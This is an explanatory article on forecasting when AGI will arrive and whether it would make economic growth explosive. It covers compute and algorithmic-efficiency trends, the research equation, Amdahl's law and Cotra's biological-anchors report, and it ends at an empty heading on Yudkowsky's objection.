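# Forecasting when AGI will arrive, and whether economic growth would become explosive, from technical trends

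## What is being forecast and the ideas the forecasts use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes an early attempt to predict its arrival in *AI Futures Model* (2025), an account of the group's own methods. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the number of operations per second in a human brain to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Forecasters now have far more to measure: the computing power ("compute") that goes into AI systems, the efficiency of the algorithms, the difficulty of the tasks the systems complete, and how much the systems help the engineers who build them. Economists also study how AGI would affect the growth of output. According to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021),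 world output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Davidson calls a rate ten times as high "explosive growth".

### Two separate questions

The forecasts address when AGI, or AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, will arrive, and whether output would then grow explosively. Davidson estimated a separate probability for each question. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind his report, he put more than 30% on human-level AI arriving early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100, and more than one third on explosive growth following if it did. Multiplying the two gives his headline figure of at least 10%. Forecasts of AGI have moved much earlier since 2021, but even if AI were certain to arrive in time, his second estimate would still put the probability of explosive growth at only a little more than one third.

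AGI could arrive while growth stays ordinary, or nearly so. RAND, a US policy research organisation, simulated an economy in which autonomous AI can replace human workers completely and compared it with one in which AI only assists them. Annual GDP growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average when AI could replace workers. Added to a 3% trend, that gives growth of just under 7%, less than a quarter of the explosive rate. Output would double about every ten years. RAND considers this an upper bound because the simulation assumes that companies successfully deploy safe and reliable AI.

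AI could advance rapidly without making economic growth explosive. According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, AI that automated every remote job would raise output a great deal but probably would not make it explode, because most jobs require someone to act in the physical world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes another way this could happen. AI might improve quickly at the optimisation problems inside AI research, where a computer can easily check an answer, but slowly at the wider range of work that customers pay for. AI research would then accelerate without a matching acceleration in output.

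Models of explosive growth without AGI are harder to construct. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and include a case in which machines replace workers only in building more machines. Consumption can then rise rapidly while workers keep a constant share of income. But this result depends on one particular form of production function, and they set it aside.

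### The targets

Forecasters predict different milestones, and the differences are not obvious from the milestones' names. In the table, the wording for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers. The automated coder milestone comes from the AI Futures Project, and the growth test follows *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

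| Target | The bar | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI takes over all the coding work of an AI company | Skill in one trade |
| AGI | AI can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people | Capability |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability and cost |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | Capability and cost |
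| Transformative AI | AI changes the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Effect on the world |
| Explosive growth | World output in one year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year | Measured output |

"Human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) has more than one definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that asked most respondents about HLMI, defined as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That threshold is much easier to meet than another definition of HLMI, which requires machines to do every task at lower cost than any human worker.

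High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour look like nearly the same event, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, but respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues placed them about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Their possible explanations include the framing of the questions and respondents reading "full automation" as requiring employers to adopt the machines, although the questionnaire told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". That misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment.

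In the AI Futures Project's model, an automated coder comes well before anything like AGI. Two milestones lie between them: an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete, then a superintelligent researcher. Next comes "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Reporting the date for automated coding as the date for AGI therefore leaves out most of the model.

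The term "transformative AI" creates a different problem. Sarma and colleagues note that some forecasters define it as requiring a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. This definition assumes that transformative AI would make growth explosive, so a forecast of when it will arrive is also a forecast of when explosive growth will begin.

Sarma and colleagues suggest checking whether a forecast concerns the first existence of a capability, its use in ordinary products and workflows, or a measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different things. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector lagged first adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so that interval may be a poor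 guide for AI.

### Growth rates and kinds of growth

Anything that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and about 2.6 years at 30%. Over 25 years, 3% growth roughly doubles an economy, while 30% growth multiplies it by about 700. Erdil and Besiroglu measure the 30% against the previous peak so that a rebound from a war or a crash does not count as explosive growth.

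Growth at a constant 30% is still exponential. Much of the argument about AI concerns processes whose growth rate rises, and these come in two kinds. The table shows how a quantity that starts at 2 and reaches 4 after one year grows under three laws.

| Years elapsed | Exponential: doubles every year | Double exponential: squares every year | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
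|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 1.75 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | infinite |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | – |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | – |

The hyperbolic column ends because its doubling times of 1, ½, ¼, … years add up to 2 years, so infinitely many doublings happen within that time. The double exponential eventually overtakes every exponential, but its value is finite on every date.

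Models of AI progress often miss this distinction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) attributes this to the use of a convenient equation, dA/dt = k·A^p, where A is the level of AI capability and p sets how strongly the current level feeds further gains. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. If p equals 1, growth is exponential, and if p is above 1, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. No value of p gives the middle column, so a modeller who uses this equation to get accelerating growth also gets a singularity. The equation dA/dt = A·log A does give the middle column. To test whether an equation produces a singularity, Ord adds up the time that each small gain takes by integrating 1/(dA/dt) from the starting level to infinity. For the hyperbolic column, dA/dt is A²/4 and the total is exactly two years, while for A·log A the total is infinite.

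Few people in the field, if any, expect a real quantity to become infinite. Ord takes the vertical asymptote to mark the time by which something the model leaves out must have taken over, and he thinks the curve could still fit well across many orders of magnitude before then. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a cautionary precedent. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and their curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed instead. Such errors are hard to catch early because the three laws in the table differ by less than a factor of 1.5 after a year and a half, which is well within the noise of most measures of AI capability.

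### Elasticity, complements and substitutes

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. When output is a power of the input, Y = X^a, the exponent a is the elasticity. With a = 0.5, a 1% increase in the input raises output by 0.5%, and doubling the input multiplies output by about 1.41. When an input affects an output through a chain of steps, the elasticities of the steps multiply. If better algorithms raise capability with an elasticity of 0.5, and capability raises research output with an elasticity of 0.8, then better algorithms raise research output with an elasticity of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

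Inputs are complements when a shortage of one limits what more of the other can do, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Economists write the range between the extremes as

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is machines, L is human labour and ρ says how easily one stands in for the other. Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that output is 1, and machines then multiply a hundredfold while labour stays put. With perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) output rises to 50.5. At ρ = 0, the so-called Cobb–Douglas case, it rises to 10. At ρ = −1 it reaches only 1.98, and no number of machines will ever take it past 2. Trammell and Korinek put today's economy at ρ of zero or below. For them the central question is whether AI lets machines replace labour closely enough for the accumulation of machines to drive growth by itself.

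### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law applies the idea of complements to a job made of many tasks, all of them necessary. Suppose the whole job takes one unit of time, and automation cuts the time for a share f of it to almost nothing. The rest still takes 1 − f, so

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

Automating a quarter of the work gives a 1.33x speedup, half gives 2x, 90% gives 10x and 99% gives 100x. Most of the gain comes from the last few percent. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed, just as going from zero to 50% does.

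METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses this law in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model's author, Thomas Kwa, assumed that f for AI research was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.33x to 2x. He calls his parameter values educated guesses.

People often make two mistakes when applying the formula. The first is forgetting that it assumes automated tasks take no time. If AI does 90% of the work only five times faster than people did, the whole job goes 3.6 times faster. The second is treating f as a share of output, when it is a share of working time. Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's code, and writing code used to take a quarter of its engineers' hours. Then f is 0.2 and the speed-up is 1.25x, not the 5x you would get by setting f to 0.8.

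### The research equation

Most models of AI speeding up AI research share one equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, usually algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability), and R is research effort. The exponent λ captures the loss from duplicated work, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". Doubling research effort doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

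Dividing both sides by A gives the technology's growth rate, R^λ/A^β. Constant research effort produces exponential progress if β is zero, but if β is positive the growth rate falls as A rises, so steady growth requires ever more research. For that reason economists call the model semi-endogenous. In the steady state, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for this ratio in the US economy as a whole, though software may behave quite differently. At that ratio, research effort has to grow by 10% a year to sustain productivity growth of about 3.2%.

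Defining R involves a further choice, because AI research uses compute for experiments as well as labour. METR multiplies the two, each raised to its own exponent, and the exponent on labour is between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. At 0.25, making the workforce ten times as productive through automation multiplies research output by only 1.8. The 10x speed-up that Amdahl's law gives at 90% automation therefore applies to labour, and a forecaster who treats it as the speed-up of AI progress leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

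Once AI does the research, R grows along with A. In Ord's version, the exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β, and with hardware fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if λ exceeds β. Erdil and Besiroglu write φ for β. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, but elsewhere r usually means the ratio λ/β. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ = β.

### The order of work

A forecast that answers both questions goes through these steps, though many published ones stop partway.

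1. Fix the target and write down the test that would show it had arrived.
2. Project the inputs: spending, chips, researchers and algorithmic efficiency. Physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute.
3. Estimate how much effective compute the target requires, from the human brain or some other anchor, or extend a measured trend in capability until it crosses the bar.
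4. Measure how much AI already speeds up AI research, project the automated share f, and feed the gain back into R. This usually brings the date forward.
5. Test whether the loop would keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or chips.
6. Look for shortages of compute or data that would slow it down.
7. Put the resulting AI into a model of the whole economy, including the tasks that stay slow, and see whether output growth reaches 30% a year.
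8. Compare the answers with surveys, prediction markets and the record of earlier forecasts.

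## Projecting compute, spending and algorithmic efficiency

If the physical compute in a leading training run grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x. A forecaster can split the growth in physical compute into growth in spending and growth in computing power per dollar, which is useful because money can run short while chips keep improving. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x. Multiplying these gives 5.2x, close to the 5x annual growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020.

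### Compute, chips and power

The 5x figure describes single training runs. Most other measures of AI compute grow more slowly, and anyone forecasting several years ahead has to choose among them. The row on American spending comes from *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026). The other rows come from the dashboard, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series of short analyses, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

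| Quantity | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5x a year | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | About 4x a year | 2023 to 2025 |
| World stock of AI computing power | About 3x | 2025 |
| AI computing capacity, latest figure | 2.6x | Year to November 2026 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x a year | Since 2024 |
| US spending on AI compute | More than 2.4x a year | 2024 and 2025 |
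| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | About 1.7x a year | 2025, with similar plans for 2026 |

Spending growth of 1.7x and chip improvement of 1.49x multiply to 2.5x, which matches the growth in chip sales. OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's stock because the company's share of it rose, reaching 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading laboratories together start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the total. They hold about 80% within five years, after which they can grow little faster than the stock does.

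Single training runs face a similar limit. If their compute grew 5x a year until 2032 while the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6x a year, the share of that stock going into one run would rise about fiftyfold. A laboratory can make a run bigger by taking chips away from experiments and customers, but it would eventually run out of chips to move.

Analysts measure the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, since installation takes time. OpenAI's share is easier to estimate because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses chip specifications and an assumed mix of chip models to convert these figures to roughly 100,000, 400,000 and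 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Computing power grew about fourfold each year while power capacity grew about threefold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Training compute has become much harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues say that data on models released since 2024 are scarce. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, released by xAI in mid-2025, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. If the leading run had grown 5x a year, it would have been about eight times that size by November 2026. Either companies have trained such models without disclosing the compute, or the trend has slowed. Anson Ho observed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is evidence of a slowdown, though the same lack of data weakens it.

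### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is a residual: the gain in capability that extra compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to the way economists estimate technical progress, as the growth in output left over after they have counted labour and capital. In logarithms,

efficiency growth = (capability growth ÷ elasticity of capability to compute) − compute growth

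The elasticity of capability with respect to training compute should be estimated from models that share a training recipe and differ only in compute. Otherwise the estimate includes some of the effect of better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses two such families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a given probability. It finds an elasticity of about 0.454, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%.

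To take an example with round numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, so effective compute grew about 13.7x a year. If physical compute grew 4x a year, or 1.39 in logarithms, the remaining 1.23 is efficiency growth of 3.4x a year. If physical compute instead grew 5x, efficiency grew only 2.7x.

The product of the compute and efficiency figures is 13.7x either way. Poor compute data therefore affect how progress is divided between the two, but not the total, provided both figures come from the same calculation. A forecaster who takes a high compute figure from one source and a high efficiency figure from another may count some of the progress twice.

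Published estimates of the residual cover different parts of training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It found that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7x a year that is usually rounded to 3x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and estimates the effect of compute from families of models that share a training recipe.

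| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%) | Pretraining only |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 2x to 37x (95%) | Progress in time horizon, with some gains from later training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6x | 2x to 50x, across model families | Progress on benchmarks, mostly from pretraining |
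| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | All training, including post-training; Ho's own best guess |

The later estimates in the table include more of the training process, and the ranges overlap so much that the rate of progress could have been constant. The rise from 3x to 10x therefore does not establish that progress accelerated. Ho thinks progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. But companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend.

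Results also depend on the choice of models. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considers only the models with the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate rises to 9x, with a range from 3x to 40x. The estimated effect of compute is much weaker for the Llama 3.1 family than for earlier Llama models, and a weaker effect means attributing more of the progress to efficiency.

Ho acknowledges flaws in both methods. His 2024 model wrongly assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. The simpler method, which tracks how the compute needed for a fixed score falls over time, often relies on only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute.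 Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year.

Efficiency can also rise without any new algorithm. Laboratories have improved their data, partly by training small models on the output of large ones. Standard estimates count the small model's compute but not the large model's, which overstates the gain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability, and this overstatement helps explain its figure. The figure is useful for predicting how soon a smaller company can match today's best model, but it is a poor guide to progress at the frontier, because small models trained this way need a larger model to learn from.

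Falling prices offer another check on estimates of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post that collects such estimates, cites a study that divided the fall in the price of open models by the fall in hardware prices, leaving a gain of about 3x a year from algorithms. This figure reflects the cost of running models more than the cost of training them. The same post cites a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

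For a projection, 3x and 10x are reasonable low and high cases. The 3x comes from a fitted model of pretraining alone. Ho's 10x covers the efficiency of all training, which is what a forecaster needs, but it is a judgement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs, so both figures may depend on continued growth in compute.

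### What could slow the inputs

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027. Longer runs than that are probably not worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way. If training time stops growing, growth in training compute would slow from 5x a year to 3.6x, unless companies make up the difference with more chips.

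More chips need more buildings and electricity. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so sites already under construction will determine much of the capacity available in 2028. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The capacity of the largest single site would then grow a little over 2x a year. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will grow 2.5x a year from 2025, down from about 3x.

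Chip production has its own bottlenecks, which in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory rather than the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's research index, *Our latest work*. Manufacturers can sometimes clear such bottlenecks quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

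Money looks like the firmest limit on compute growth. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Suppose the leading laboratories' compute could grow only as fast as the world's whole stock of AI compute. If compute per dollar improves 1.49x a year, keeping their compute growing at 4x a year would require spending to grow 2.7x a year (4/1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of world output. Cunningham and colleagues raise the concern that productivity may grow too slowly to keep paying for AI research, citing *Running out of GDP*, a forthcoming paper by the economist Basil Halperin. Spending could keep growing that fast only if AI itself made the economy grow much faster, so anyone who projects 4x compute growth into the 2030s is already assuming something close to explosive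 economic growth.

Local opposition has had less effect so far. Citing *The Economist*, Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. The three-year total is less than a tenth of one year's worldwide spending. Opposition would matter more if it spread to the few sites large enough for frontier training.

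Laboratories can also pause research deliberately, and if chip deliveries continue, the resulting delay is shorter than the pause. Suppose every leading laboratory halts work on algorithms for two months while compute grows 2.6x a year. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise have grown 3x a year, they lose a factor of 3^(1/6), or about 1.2. Effective compute would normally grow 7.8x a year (2.6 × 3), so they end up about a month behind. A pause that delays products sets them back further, because it reduces the revenue that pays for the next data centre. Cunningham and colleagues expect even minor friction in deployment to slow further scaling. A short research pause is therefore best modelled as a one-off delay, and a lasting restriction as a lower growth rate.

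### How a compute slowdown delays capabilities

Slower growth in compute could also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues model this with the research equation introduced earlier, but they replace research effort with experimental compute, the compute spent on research runs. The steady-state ratio λ/β, which they expect to apply after a transition of some months, then links the growth of efficiency to that of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total, then

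growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where ε is the elasticity of horizon to compute. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so they treat the multiplier as constant. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, reported by *The Information*, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

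The evidence for the multiplier is thin. Across 30 data points from the two model families, a single slope explains about 91% of the variation within each model and benchmark, or 95% after correcting for models trained with an inefficient balance of data and size. But the returns to compute seem to level off at the high end. When Whitfill and colleagues allow for declining returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

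A larger uncertainty is whether compute alone drives research. Compute, staff and time horizons all grew together in the years Whitfill and colleagues studied, so we cannot tell from the historical trend whether compute or staff caused the progress. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the result would not hold if AI researchers could make progress without more compute, a possibility the model excludes by assumption.

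The study's dates also start from a time horizon that doubles every seven months. Progress has since been faster on another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score built from many benchmarks. The leading score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If time horizons have sped up too, more milestones will arrive before any slowdown, and milestones will be delayed less than the study suggests.

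### A projection to 2032

In this projection, effective compute starts at 1 at the end of 2026 and physical compute grows 2.6x a year, the latest growth rate of the world's capacity. That rate is conservative for the leading laboratories at first, since their compute has been growing faster than the world total, but more realistic once they have little share left to gain. After six years, physical compute is 309 times larger. Over the same period, algorithmic efficiency rises 729-fold if it grows 3x a year and a millionfold if it grows 10x a year.

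If chips improve by 49% a year, spending must grow 1.74x a year for compute to grow 2.6x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $3 trillion in 2029 and $16 trillion in 2032, roughly an eighth of world output. The slowdown case assumes that spending stays at its 2029 level while chips keep improving at the same rate.

Compute keeps growing even if spending levels off. In a stock that has been growing 2.6x a year, the newest year's chips make up 1 − 1/2.6, or 62%, of the total. If spending stays at its 2029 level, the same money buys 1.49 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2029, adding 92% to the stock. If no old chips are retired, the stock grows 1.92x in 2030, 1.71x in 2031 and 1.62x in 2032. Over the three years it grows 5.3x, compared with 17.6x if it had kept growing 2.6x a year.

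| Case | Physical compute in 2032 | Effective compute, efficiency at 3x | Effective compute, efficiency at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 309 | 225,000 | 309 million |
| Compute slows, efficiency does not | 93 | 68,000 | 93 million |
| Compute slows, and efficiency slows in proportion | 93 | 17,000 | 5.2 million |

The bottom row applies the relationship from Whitfill and colleagues. Over the three years, compute and efficiency both grow at 58% of their old logarithmic rates, so efficiency rises 6.8x instead of 27x in the low case and 56x instead of 1,000x in the high case. By the end of 2032, effective compute is about 15 months behind schedule in both cases. If efficiency kept its old pace, the delay would be only seven months in the low case and four in the high case. The bottom-row delay keeps growing after 2032, by about seven months for each further year of flat spending, as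 compute growth settles towards 1.49x.

Choosing 10x instead of 3x changes the table much more, by a factor of nearly 1,400 by 2032 without a slowdown. It does not necessarily change the date of AGI as much. If efficiency has been growing 10x a year, past gains in capability took more effective compute than the 3x figure implies, and a forecaster who extends the trend should expect future gains to take more as well. The higher rate brings AGI much closer only if the effective compute AGI requires is estimated independently of that trend, for example from the human brain.

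## Estimating the requirement from brains and learning speed

The best-known estimate of how much compute AGI needs comes from the 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines* by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, and estimated when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies were at work. Nobody knew how to build such a model, so she estimated how much computation its training might take from comparisons with biology, which she called "biological anchors".

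### From synapses to a training run

Cotra began by estimating the speed of the brain. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021) that a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, does the equivalent of one to ten arithmetic operations each time it fires, which is about once a second. For the whole brain, that comes to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nerve cells may also compute internally, but synapses outnumber them a thousand to one, so this would matter only if a cell did more than a thousand times as much computation internally as a synapse does. Cotra put the uncertainty at a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The usual objection is that the brain does more computation than anyone has yet noticed.

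A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which she estimated would reduce the computation required by a factor of ten. But engineers tend to do worse than evolution, as a comparison of cameras with eyes suggests, so she increased the requirement by a factor of a hundred. Her model therefore needs 10¹⁶ operations per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second.

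The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of Cotra's report. Cotra gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

| Anchor | What it takes as the guide | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized model with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
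| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized model with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same model with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

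Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural-network anchors. A larger model has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and needs more data points to set them. What counts as a data point depends on how long the model must act before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that plays StarCraft gets it after about ten minutes. Cotra calls this delay the effective horizon.

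training compute = operations per subjective second × effective horizon in seconds × data points

A commenter on Cotra's later update gives her median as 22 trillion data points. At 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, training then takes 2.2×10²⁹ operations for each second of horizon. A horizon of 32 seconds requires 7×10³⁰ operations and a horizon of one year requires 7×10³⁶, both somewhat below the medians in the table. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. She could not extrapolate or calculate it, and changing it can shift the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

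The genome anchor describes a search for a good learning algorithm, similar to evolution's search but more efficient. Cotra gave it less weight because developers do not build models that way and similar attempts had not worked well. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

She admitted that the weights were subjective. She gave less weight to the low compute estimates, partly because if a transformative model could have been built for a million dollars in 2020, somebody would probably have done it. Equal weights gave a similar chance of transformative AI within 30 years but a quite different chance within five or ten. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (2022), the economist David Roodman objected mainly to the "ecumenical" way the report combined the anchors. An average over anchors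 13 orders of magnitude apart mostly reflects the forecaster's choice of weights.

### What the lifetime comparison shows

A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 32 (about a billion seconds). The largest published estimate of training compute, for Grok 4, is 5×10²⁶ operations, 500 times as many. Yet models still fall short of skilled people at ordinary office work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on its own work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee.

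On the central estimate, a training run can use far more computation than a human upbringing without producing AGI. Either current algorithms get less out of each operation than the brain does, or the estimate for the brain is too low. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the lifetime total is 10²⁶, and the gap between that total and Grok 4's training compute shrinks from 500x to 5x. The lifetime total also leaves out whatever evolution built into the newborn brain. We can't tell from the gap how much compute current methods would need to produce AGI, which could be ten times Grok 4's or a billion times.

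Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor was 10²⁸ operations rather than 10²⁴, because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than people. This median also assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to 1.2×10²⁹ operations at 2020 efficiency, or 5×10³¹ if it grew 10x a year. Developers have probably passed the lifetime median, which is evidence against that anchor for current methods, but they have not reached the short-horizon median of 10³².

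### How the median came out at 2050

To turn the requirement into dates, Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The model gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

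Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the error to algorithmic efficiency. Cotra assumed progress equivalent to about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. She had relied on a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed progress would be even slower for a transformative task, because researchers can't optimise for it directly as they can for a simple benchmark. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

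According to the retrospective, effective compute grew 10.7x a year, compared with an expected 3.6x. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3×10³⁴. Closing that gap takes roughly 21 years at 3.6x a year and 11 years at 10.7x, so the date moves from 2041 to 2031. John Crox reviewed Davidson's later model of AI takeoff, which builds on Cotra's. When he replaced the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, he got 2030.

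Astral Codex Ten counts this as a success for the method because 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect. But agreement with other forecasts is a weak test, and correcting the growth rates does not test the estimated requirement.

By 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra had moved her median to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. She now thought that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that a model might learn to do it with short-horizon training. Her earlier estimate had also started from a figure for compute per dollar that was nearly ten times too low. By 2026 she was forecasting from measured capabilities instead. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she gave AI a 10% chance of fully automating AI research by the end of that year, and thought it much more likely over the next three to five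 years.

### Yudkowsky's objection

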